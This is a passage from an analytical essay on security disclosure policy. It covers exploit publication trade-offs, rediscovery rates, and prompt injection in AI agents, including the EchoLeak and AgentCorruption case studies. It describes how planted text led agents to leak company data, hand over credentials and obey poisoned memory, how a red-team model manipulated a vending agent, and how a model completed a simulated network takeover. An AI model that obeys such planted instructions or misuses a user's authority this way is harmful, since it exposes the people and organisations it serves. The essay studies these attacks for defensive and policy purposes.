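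If this pattern is general, withholding a proof of concept will delay some attackers but leave many others unaffected, because they can work from the announcement or, as Arora and colleagues suggested, from the patch. The announcement is much harder to withhold, because owners need it to know they should install the patch.

These distinctions are hard to apply to a real case such as React2Shell, the flaw in React Server Components. The rapid attacks that JPCERT/CC described fit the view that disclosure sets off attacks. But a day after the disclosure, Rapid7 knew of no genuine public exploit, so any successful attack by then probably relied on the attacker's own work or on code shared privately.

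If a database recorded the first supposed exploit posted by then, it would date the release of an exploit before nearly all the attacks, even though the code did not work. To link a break-in to a publication, investigators need a copy of the intruder's exploit to compare with the published ones.

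## When faster fixes outweigh faster attacks, and what AI-written exploits change

Publishing an exploit tends to speed up both patches and attacks, so its effect on users depends on which it speeds up more. A simple calculation shows how large an increase in attacks an earlier patch can offset. The answer depends heavily on how quickly users install the patch and whether attackers would have found the flaw anyway. AI systems that can write exploits complicate the comparison because attackers who have them need less help from researchers.

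### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Let harm be the number of systems that attackers break into:

H = N × a × D

N is the number of exposed systems. The attack rate, a, is the daily chance that attackers break into a given system, and D is the number of days until the fix. With 10,000 systems and a daily chance of 1 in 10,000, attackers break into about one system a day. If the flaw stays secret and the vendor takes 90 days to fix it, attackers break into about 90 systems.

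Suppose that publication gets the fix out in 55 days instead, a gain of 35 days, as Arora and colleagues estimated for the early 2000s. At the same attack rate, attackers would break into 55 systems. If the rate rose by half, they would break into about 83, which is still an improvement, but if it doubled they would break into 110. Writing a₀ for the attack rate when the flaw is secret and a₁ for the rate when it is public, the two outcomes are equal when:

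a₁ / a₀ = 90 / 55 ≈ 1.64

Publication therefore reduces harm only if the attack rate rises by less than about 64%.

Because this limit is a percentage, it allows very few extra attacks on a flaw that hardly anyone was exploiting. If nobody was exploiting it, the earlier fix prevents no attacks, and every attack after publication adds harm. By contrast, a vendor that hurries to meet an agreed deadline shortens D while the flaw is still secret, so the attack rate need not rise before the fix.

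The example so far assumes that every system gets the fix on the day the vendor releases it. A researcher who then waits one more day before releasing exploit code does no harm, because no system is still exposed. But most users are slower. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses earlier measurements in which half of the affected systems had the patch after about 100 days. If owners install it at a steady rate, the average wait is 144 days.

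Adding 144 days to both cases in the example gives an average exposure of 234 days if the flaw stays secret and 199 days if someone publishes it. The attack rate can now rise by only 18% before publication does more harm than good. If the researcher holds the code back until the fix is out, the higher rate applies only to the last 144 days, and the limit rises to 24%. Publicity may also make owners install the fix sooner. If it cut their average wait from 144 days to 100, the limit would be 51% even with the code published immediately.

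| Case | Average exposure if secret | Average exposure if published | Rise in attack rate that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone installs the fix at once | 90 days | 55 days | 64% |
| Everyone installs at once, and the code comes out after the fix | 90 days | 55 days | No limit, because no system is still exposed |
| Owners install slowly | 234 days | 199 days | 18% |
| Owners install slowly, and the code comes out with the fix | 234 days | 199 days | 24%, counted from the fix |
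| Publicity makes owners install sooner | 234 days | 155 days | 51% |
| No fix exists | No end | No end | Any rise, unless owners protect themselves |

In the last case, publication can reduce harm only by reducing the number of exposed systems, for example by persuading owners to switch off the affected feature. If the attack rate rises by half, a third of owners have to switch it off to keep harm from increasing.

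*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a flaw of this kind in door locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way for someone with one ordinary key to a building to work out the master key. He wrote that there was no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks by hand. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed norms from computer security, which made more sense for products that a vendor can update.

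### Why installation matters more than patch writing

A constant attack rate is unrealistic because attackers usually need time to develop an exploit. Lohn and Jackson account for this by multiplying the share of systems still unpatched each day by the chance that an exploit exists that day. They consider only flaws that become public before a patch does, which were 22% of the flaws in the data they used.

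In their model, the share of systems that an attacker could break into peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year. (The example above also involves 55 days, but this is a coincidence.) If vendors wrote every patch instantly, this share would fall only a little, because most of the delay comes from installation. Installing patches five times faster would help much more, even if attackers had an exploit on the first day.

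The model assumes that the speeds of patching and exploit development are independent, which Lohn and Jackson admit may be wrong. But its main lesson doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The best-documented benefit of publication is that vendors write patches sooner, and writing the patch is the smaller part of the delay. Publication helps much more if it also gets owners to install the patch, but the evidence for that is weaker.

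### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity" while soldiers say "loose lips sink ships". He presented the work to the Full Disclosure mailing list, whose members favoured openness, in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004). Swire sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, as described in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*.

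| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The open-source view assumes that disclosure helps attackers little, leads to better defences and spreads those defences to other users. The military view assumes the opposite. For example, a map of a minefield is very useful to the enemy, and the army that laid the mines learns little from publishing it. A public exploit demonstration usually falls under information sharing, because it can greatly help both attackers and defenders, so neither view is enough to decide whether to publish it.

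Swire also explains why secrecy tends to work less well for software than for a military base. A hidden defence is most effective against the first attack, but someone who buys a copy of a program can easily attack it as often as they like and learn from each failure. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) notes that Swire's model has a variable for how much an attacker learns from each attempt, although Swire ranks it only as high or low.

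Disclosure helps defenders most when a product has many independent users, when nobody can warn them without also warning attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. How much it helps can differ between users of the same product. In the case of the n8n flaw, all three conditions applied to people who ran their own servers, and they needed the announcement. The company upgraded its cloud customers itself, so they were safe without it.

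### Whether attackers would find the flaw anyway

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla raised a more basic doubt the same year. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw in a popular program. If the researcher reports it, the vendor announces a fix, and attackers use the announcement to target everyone who hasn't installed the fix. If the researcher says nothing, harm follows only if an attacker later finds the same flaw independently, which is called rediscovery.

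Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost of attacks only if:

p (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

Here p is the probability that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. C_priv is the cost of attacks while only a few attackers know about the flaw, and C_pub is the cost of attacks after it becomes public. C_pub appears on both sides because Rescorla assumes that a flaw attackers are using will eventually become public.

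The condition is hard to meet. If secret attacks would do a quarter as much damage as public ones, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80%. If that chance is 20%, secret attacks would have to do more than four times as much damage as public ones.

To estimate p, Rescorla used a public vulnerability database to test whether discoveries slow down as a program ages, as they should if researchers are using up a limited supply of flaws. He found little sign of this and could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which would mean a supply so large that two people would rarely find the same flaw. Even the reading most favourable to disclosure implied that finding half of a program's flaws takes years. Rescorla gives 2.5 years in one place and about 3.5 in another.

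Disclosure looks better if someone will eventually rediscover every flaw, but it still makes the harm happen sooner, and economists usually count a future cost as smaller than the same cost today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to be 12% more costly than discovery by a researcher to justify disclosure, and at a rate of 12% it would have to be 52% more costly. Rescorla doubted that the difference was even 10%, because attackers' secrets tend to leak and patching is so slow that much of the damage comes after disclosure, whoever finds the flaw.

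Rescorla's argument has limits, some of which he pointed out. It covers routine reports of familiar kinds of flaw, so it gives little reason to oppose research that reveals a new technique, as Michael Lynn's talk on Cisco's routers did. The result could also change if vendors can fix flaws without revealing them. He left out the possibility that embarrassment makes vendors write safer software, for which he knew of no good data. Later research on patch speed doesn't fill this gap, because it measures how quickly vendors repair flaws, not how many they create.

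Critics focused on the low value of p. One mailing list member said that, in his experience, people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that nobody had studied the question enough. Cramer (2004), writing on Bugtraq, objected to how Rescorla inferred a low chance of rediscovery from the large number of bugs in software.

Two studies published in 2017 gave very different estimates of how often vulnerabilities are rediscovered. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. According to Naked Security, they found that other people rediscovered between 15% and 20% of them within a year, and up to 23% of those in Android. A fifth of the Android rediscoveries came in the same month as the original discovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of secret exploits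 and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year.

The samples probably explain much of the difference. Many researchers search Android and web browsers at the same time, often for payment, while the owner of a secret collection can keep only flaws that others have not yet reported. Neither figure is the p in Rescorla's formula. Many of the people who rediscovered flaws in the first study were probably researchers who did not intend to attack anyone, and the second figure necessarily leaves out attackers who found a flaw and kept quiet. Both figures also cover only one year, although a flaw can survive for many years.

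AI may be making rediscovery more likely. If researchers and attackers run similar models on the same code, they will probably find more of the same flaws than people working separately would. That would strengthen the case for telling the vendor quickly, but not for telling the public right away.

### Why publication may help defence less in AI

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because it feared misuse. OpenAI called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Its critics used arguments from the same field, saying that bad actors would build such a model anyway and that defenders needed access to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether these arguments hold outside computer security.

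Like Rescorla, they first ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge without the publication, but they also ask this about defenders. They then ask whether each side could use what it learned. Publication helps attackers most in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", where people are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it. Working code extends this zone to people with much less skill.

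Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would hold anything back. The two suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

For defenders, the main questions are whether an effective fix exists and how hard it is to spread. Software vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install updates automatically. Misuse of AI often takes advantage of ordinary social habits, which are harder to change. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case in which criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's trust in familiar voices, and society would lose something useful if that trust disappeared.

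Software that detects AI-generated material offers only partial protection against misuse. Attackers can revise their output until it passes a public detector, and checking telephone calls for artificial voices might require surveillance and would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

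Their examples concern AI that people use to deceive others, whereas an exploit against an AI agent is an attack on a product. The agent's vendor can often update it for every customer at once, which makes the case more like ordinary software. But their framework also distinguishes weaknesses "baked into the fundamentals" of a system from those that a small change could remove. A small change can easily remove an ordinary bug in an agent, but it may not remove the weakness behind indirect prompt injection, so a published attack of that kind may be closer to the case in which no fix exists.

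### More disclosures without more known attacks

If each disclosure brings new attacks, as Rescorla feared, a sudden large increase in disclosures should bring many more attacks. Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, caused such an increase. Mosk compared 13 participating companies with 267 Chinese companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded, from six months before the launch to six months after. The method assumes that without the project, disclosures by both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate.

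Relative to the Chinese companies, the participants more than doubled their disclosures, adding about 36 per company each month, and did not take longer to repair flaws. High-impact flaws rose by even more than the total, so the additional flaws were not trivial. Yet the share of the participants' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds from its earlier level of 1.4%.

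The share fell because the participants disclosed more flaws, not because attackers exploited fewer. Mosk found no change in the number of exploited flaws when he compared the participants with 26 large companies outside China. Both before and after the launch, the participants disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. If attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and the companies then disclose 1,000 more that nobody attacks, the share halves, but the number of exploited flaws is still 14.

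Even so, the result is mildly encouraging. The new disclosures gave attackers many more flaws to exploit, but there is no evidence that they did so. Compared with the 26 other companies, public exploit code for the participants' flaws grew by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk thinks attackers may have limited capacity and choose only the flaws that promise the best return. If so, extra disclosures would do less harm than Rescorla assumed, at least until attackers can also use AI to exploit more flaws.

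The evidence has several weaknesses. Anthropic chose the participants, and Chinese companies disclose flaws under stricter state rules. The estimated rise in disclosures was about 40% and statistically weak when measured against the 26 other companies, which Mosk could follow only until May 2026. Exploited flaws are also rare, and one comparison rests on 59 at the participating companies and eight at the Chinese ones. The data can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise, and Mosk calls the fall in the exploited share suggestive. He could not observe whether users installed the fixes, and his count excludes attacks that came to light after three months.

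The study also covers only flaws disclosed by vendors, who decided when to announce them and usually had a fix ready. It did not compare flaws that researchers demonstrated on stage with similar flaws that vendors announced quietly. The study therefore supports finding and fixing more flaws, but it gives little guidance on whether to publish an exploit.

### What withheld code still buys

Withholding exploit code gives users time to install the fix only if attackers have no other quick way to obtain an exploit. For open-source software, they may be able to develop one from the fix itself. *Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVE entries with a patch on GitHub. In 97.1% of cases, the fix was public before the CVE entry, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147. Anyone watching the project's code could have studied the fix during that time.

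These figures cover only flaws whose entries link to a patch on GitHub, so they exclude products such as Windows, whose source code is not public. A CVE entry may also appear later than the vendor's own announcement. A change in a project's code must still be released as an update before users can install it, which makes the gap worse for them because attackers may be able to see the fix in the meantime.

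Maintainers have long tried to make such repairs hard to notice. PentesterLab (2026), a company that trains security testers, writes about fixes that had uninformative descriptions or were mixed in with many unrelated changes. This worked reasonably well, it says, because few people would read thousands of changed lines to find the one that mattered, but an AI model can read all of them.

Models can now also do much of the work that follows. Mosk cites an April 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network with no active defenders. The model completed every step, from reconnaissance to full takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. An attacker with a model this capable may gain little from a researcher's published exploit code.

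Not every attacker has an AI model that can write exploits. According to Mosk, developers restrict high-risk hacking uses in the public versions of their models and offer less restricted versions only to vetted professionals. He also cites tests by the UK institute in which the leading Chinese models did about as well on hacking tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. Withholding exploit code can therefore still delay attackers who depend on weaker or restricted models, though the delay will shrink as those models improve.

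In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, Douglas McKee of Rapid7 argues that researchers should keep publishing such code. He says that sophisticated attackers will write their own exploits for any flaw worth using, and if the code stays secret, only they will understand the attack. With public code, defenders can check whether their protections work, and security companies can use AI to write detection rules within seconds. McKee admits that unskilled attackers also use public code and that reckless disclosure can do harm.

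His opening example weakens his argument. He says attackers used a public proof of concept for the React2Shell flaw against more than 50 organisations within hours, before the victims could patch. If public code enabled those attacks, detection rules written within seconds did not prevent them. A rule protects only organisations that have installed it in a detection system, and many owners of vulnerable software have neither the system nor the rule.

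Shevlane and Dafoe's framework offers another reply. They recommend considering all potential attackers and warn against judging a publication by the most capable, who gain least from it. Public code mainly helps less skilled attackers, who may be far more numerous. Researchers can also share the code privately with the companies that write detection rules. This doesn't reach every defender, and the code may leak, but it provides much of the benefit McKee describes without releasing the exploit to everyone on the same day.

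AI weakens the arguments both for and against publishing exploits. If a model can produce an exploit from a public fix, withholding the researcher's version protects users less. But defenders can use models too, so they need the researcher's version less for testing. The main unique benefit of a public demonstration is proof that persuades a doubtful vendor or a busy administrator, and a video or talk can often provide that proof without the code.

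How long to withhold the exploit code depends mostly on how fast users install the fix. At the rate Lohn and Jackson use, about a fifth of systems would have the fix after 30 days and half after 100, so a month's delay would protect few users. If a product updates itself within days, the same delay could protect nearly all of its users.

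## Why fixing one prompt injection seldom removes the weakness

Withholding an exploit until users have installed the fix makes sense only if there is a fix. Cisco repaired the fault that Michael Lynn had used on stage, and Fiat Chrysler closed the access point that Miller and Valasek had used to hack into the Jeep. When an AI agent obeys a planted instruction, the vendor often has no comparable fault to repair. The vendor can block the wording that worked, but the agent may still obey the same instruction in other words.

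### One stream of text

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains the difficulty by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. An attacker types part of a command into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which carries it out. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

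Language models receive instructions and data together, as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers can label a web page as data or train the model to give its user's instructions priority. Both make attacks less likely to succeed. But the labels are only more text for the model to interpret, and the model may not always follow the priority it has learned. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

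He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can always reword an instruction. Blocking one wording is like patching the one bug Lynn used, which left his technique available for other bugs.

A router has no legitimate reason to run a stranger's code, so Cisco could try to prevent it altogether. But someone who asks an agent to deal with their inbox wants it to act on some of the requests it finds there. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its browser agent, advises users to avoid such broad instructions because they make it easier for hidden content to steer the agent.

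### Three kinds of agent flaw

Some flaws in agents are much easier to fix than this. They fall into three kinds, according to what a repair involves.

| Kind of flaw | What the vendor or owner can do | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A bug in the software around the model | Patch it | Copies that nobody has updated |
| Excessive permissions or unsafe defaults | Narrow the agent's access, or make it ask before acting | Any harm the remaining permissions allow |
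| The model's tendency to follow planted instructions | Retrain the model and add filters, which make attacks succeed less often | Attacks that still get through |

The n8n flaw was an ordinary bug, and a patched server no longer has it. Excessive permissions are different because the software may be working as its developers intended. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and agencies in the United States, Canada and New Zealand, gives the example of a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings instead of only its user's. The owner can remove that access, though the assistant may become less useful. The agencies treat prompt injection as a weakness that every agent inherits from its language model.

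One demonstration can involve more than one kind of flaw. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attack on an AI-run vending machine in the company's office. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in other models. It got the machine's agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, the lowest the system allowed, and to cancel another customer's order. The agent's model followed the attacker's text, but it could do this damage only because it had permission to cancel other people's orders and set prices that low. A higher minimum price would have limited the loss even if the attacker had still fooled the model.

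David C recommends limits of this kind. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that it acts with its user's authority and an attacker can always hope to trick it into misusing that authority. He favours a rule, which others had proposed, that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. A stranger cannot open the user's files, so an agent reading a stranger's email could not open them either. This would stop many attacks regardless of their wording, but it would also prevent the agent from looking something up in those files to answer a customer's email, which is the sort of work people want agents to do.

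### Two views of publishing a single injection

Many AI vendors ask researchers to report successful injections privately, as they would report a software bug. The security researcher Michael Bargury objected in an April 2025 essay, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. He argued that blocking one prompt creates "an illusion of security", because another will surface, often the same day. When a vendor calls the problem fixed, its customers stop worrying about a danger that remains.

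Bargury sees a successful injection as a demonstration of the vendor's choice between power and risk. He thinks customers need vivid examples to decide whether to accept that choice, and that vendors will not hold back powerful features without public pressure. He would keep vulnerability disclosure for mistakes in an agent's design and treat particular prompts like malware. When researchers find a new virus, they quickly publish its hash, a short fingerprint that lets security software recognise the file, rather than reporting the virus to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

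The malware comparison is weakest on this last point. A hash helps defenders recognise a malicious file without giving anyone a copy. A hash of a prompt would be of little use because it would match only that exact wording. Publishing the prompt itself would release the exploit. Bargury's argument is a stronger reason to tell people what an agent can be made to do than to publish the prompt that made it do so.

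Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes about AI security, took the opposite view in November 2025. Cox argued that publishing successful prompts makes everyone less safe precisely because nobody can patch the weakness, and that an attacker can keep varying a published prompt. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) restated this argument in its strongest form before rejecting it. In his version, injection prompts are more like zero-days, exploits for which no patch exists, than like the contents of Metasploit, a public toolkit of exploits used by security testers. The security community already agrees that researchers should not release zero-days immediately, so, the argument goes, they should show the same restraint with injection prompts.

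Miessler rejected the comparison for three reasons. Defenders need to understand how the attacks work, and a defence that stops only 50% to 90% of them (his illustrative figures) is still worth having. He also thought attackers would soon be able to generate effective prompts automatically, without help from researchers. The first reason supports explaining a technique more than releasing a working prompt. He writes that the testers he knows may describe a new class of attack but withhold the prompts that worked against their clients. He and Cox are therefore closer in practice than in their arguments.

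There is little dispute about bugs in the surrounding software. Bargury accepts that disclosure helps when a vendor can fix the flaw, and a prompt that relies on the bug stops working once users have the patch. His case is strongest for excessive permissions, because customers who learn of them can often reduce the agent's access themselves without the prompt.

A model's own tendency to follow planted instructions is hard to fix. When no fix exists, publishing an attack reduces harm only if the precautions it prompts owners to take outweigh the help it gives attackers. A published prompt helps attackers more if it works against more products.

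### How far attacks carry over

The best evidence on this comes from a public competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Participants found successful attacks on all 13 models. The success rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5 and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as shopping or medical software (4.8%), followed by agents that operated a computer screen (3.1%) and agents that wrote code (2.5%).

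The organisers asked vendors to switch off any extra filters, so the rates describe the models and not the finished products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed the competition, and its models did best. But participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not have favoured Anthropic's.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If participants had been exhausting a small set of weaknesses, successes should have become less frequent. Part of the steady growth may have come from people reusing one idea with small changes, since the organisers removed only exact duplicates. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Even so, a vendor that blocked individual prompts would have had to keep blocking new ones throughout the competition.

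Dziemian and colleagues measured how well attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful ones against the original models and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first worked on. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against each of the others. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, though they succeeded 25% to 64% of the time against other weak models.

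Publishing a prompt that beats a well-defended agent may therefore endanger many products whose vendors have had no warning. The organisers limited this danger by publishing only attacks that had failed on every closed model. They shared attacks privately with companies, but no company received the attacks on its competitors' closed models. Only Anthropic received the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, for example, though they would have been very useful to the makers of weaker models. Other companies could ask the organisers to test a model against the full collection.

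The repeat runs also show how hard it is to tell whether a vendor has fixed a weakness. Many attacks failed the second time, even against the model they had originally worked against. If an attack works half the time, an unchanged agent will resist a single retest half the time, and will resist five in a row about 3% of the time. One failed attempt to repeat a reported attack is therefore very weak evidence that the vendor has fixed the problem.

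These results support Cox's concern that one published prompt can give attackers a starting point against many systems. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red supports Miessler's reply that attackers may not need published prompts. On a copy of the competition, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. But OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally, and training it took as much computing power as some of the company's largest training runs of this type. Few attackers have anything similar, so published prompts may still help less capable attackers.

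GPT-Red also gives reason to doubt Bargury's claim that a private report achieves little. Besides blocking a reported prompt, a vendor may be able to use it to identify a class of attacks and train its next model to resist them. An early version of GPT-Red discovered one such class, whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more. After OpenAI trained later models against attacks of this kind, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement for users, but telling them the problem is fixed would still be misleading.

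### Whether anyone expects a complete fix

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams, which people keep adapting. The company aims to make attacks rarer and more expensive. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar view in June 2026 from Ariel Fogel of OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance for developers. The following month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) traced all four attacks to the same flaw.

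Test results have nevertheless improved quickly. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without extra safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder reports that attacks on its successor, Opus 5, failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included. The company also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions.

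OpenAI's models have improved too. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time when GPT-Red attacked it directly through chat, and 3.77% of the time on average when the instructions were hidden in content that an agent processed. OpenAI describes the newer GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol.

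An agent can still have the weakness after a test in which no attack succeeds. Zero successes in the 129 browser scenarios would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real situations. In a broader test by Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition, attackers who had 15 tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8. The result also depends on who is attacking. GPT-5.1, for example, resisted human attackers in most scenarios but not GPT-Red.

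The success rate of attacks also depends on the agent's task. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an attack success rate of zero in a restricted coding setting. When it operated a graphical screen without safeguards, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8% chance, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 tries. Some situations must therefore have been much harder to attack than others, and an average rate does not show which ones.

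An attack that rarely succeeds can still do a lot of damage because attackers can repeat it with little effort. If someone sends the same malicious email to 10,000 people and it works on their agents 0.5% of the time, about 50 of the attacks will succeed.

The five governments' agencies therefore advise against relying on the model to protect itself. They say filters and other checks on what an agent reads can "partially mitigate" many common risks. They also advise organisations to restrict the agent's access and require human approval for important actions. Even with these precautions, they recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool.

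## What vendors changed after agent exploits were shown

Many vendors whose agents researchers exploited in 2025 and 2026 changed something in response, though they may never fully eliminate prompt injection. The table lists the main cases in order of publication. A dash marks a missing date or detail.

| Demonstration | Reported to vendor | Fixed | Published | CVE | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
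| EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Yes | Closed the demonstrated path and promised further safeguards |
| Month of AI Bugs, in 15 named products | Various dates | Many before publication | August 2025 | At least two | Varied by product |
| Comment and Control, in Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | In part | April 2026 | No | Blocked one tool and added a warning |
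| Comment and Control, in Gemini CLI Action | — | In part | April 2026 | No | Gave the model extra protective instructions |
| Comment and Control, in GitHub Copilot Agent | — | — | April 2026 | No | Classed the problem as a known limitation |
| Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome | — | — | July 2026 | — | — |
| AgentForger, in ChatGPT Workspace Agents | — | Before publication | 23 July 2026 | — | — |
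| AgentCorruption, access to credentials | 25 December 2025 | Made harder on 14 February 2026 | 8 October 2026 | — | Tightened one path |
| AgentCorruption, default permissions | 12 January 2026 | Between 22 June and 29 September 2026 | 8 October 2026 | — | Changed the design by narrowing what each agent may do |
| Lockdown Mode bypass, in ChatGPT | — | By November 2026 | November 2026 | — | Closed one path |

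Most of the fixes with a known date came before researchers published the exploit. This timing is weak evidence of why vendors made them, because researchers who follow coordinated disclosure wait for a fix before they publish. A vendor's actions between the private report and publication are better evidence.

### EchoLeak: a fix before publication

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an attacker could make it leak a company's internal data by emailing an employee. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls this the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim does not have to click anything. The attack used indirect prompt injection and got past the protections that keep each user's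 files private.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. Microsoft tried a fix in April, then found related problems in May. It completed the repair on its own servers that month, according to Information Security Buzz, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings on 11 June.

Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft took five months to address the flaw, which he considered very long for a problem of this kind. He blamed part of the delay on the flaw's novelty, because it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. OpenAI was faster to patch a much narrower flaw in ChatGPT's agent mode. It confirmed that flaw on 4 August 2025, the day the security company Aurascape reported it, and patched it within two weeks. The flaw affected only short-lived virtual machines, each tied to a single user's session, and exposed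 no customer data.

Aim's private report is the most likely reason Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, since nothing was public until the fix was complete. Microsoft may also have expected Aim, a security startup, to publish its discovery eventually. But Aim chose to wait for a complete fix, so the threat of publicity was weaker than it would have been with a fixed deadline.

Aim's publication was directed more at other companies. Gruss hoped that vendors with similar flaws "will wake up", and he thought the problem could affect Salesforce's agents and the protocol that Anthropic had created to connect AI assistants to other programs. Aim also had a commercial interest in spreading this message, because it was offering protection to clients who used other agents. It is unknown whether the publication led any of those vendors to change their products.

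Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE identifier. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. The CVE record, which GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* reproduces, names the affected product but gives no version number that customers could have used to check whether their copy was out of date. They did not need to check, because Microsoft had already updated the service for everyone, so the record was useful mainly as public documentation of the flaw.

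Gruss said Microsoft had already tried to block this kind of attack at several points before Aim bypassed its defences. He thought a lasting fix would require either special controls on each agent or a design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft said it was adding more layers of defence but did not claim to have separated instructions from data.

### AgentCorruption: a slow change to a default

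Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which companies can operate their own agents. In October 2026 Zenity, which sells security software for agents, published an attack on the platform called *AgentCorruption*. According to Cornelißen (2026), an attacker could send a single chat message to one publicly available agent and obtain the temporary credentials it used. Those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including the agents' source code, private conversations and stored passwords for other services.

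The attacker could also alter the agents' long-term memory so that the agents kept following the attacker's instructions after the stolen credentials expired. Employees would keep talking to what seemed to be a familiar company assistant.

The attack combined two weaknesses, which AWS dealt with at very different speeds. One was that an agent could access its own credentials and pass them on. Zenity reported this on 25 December 2025, and 51 days later AWS made the credentials harder to steal by moving AgentCore to a newer version of the service that issues them.

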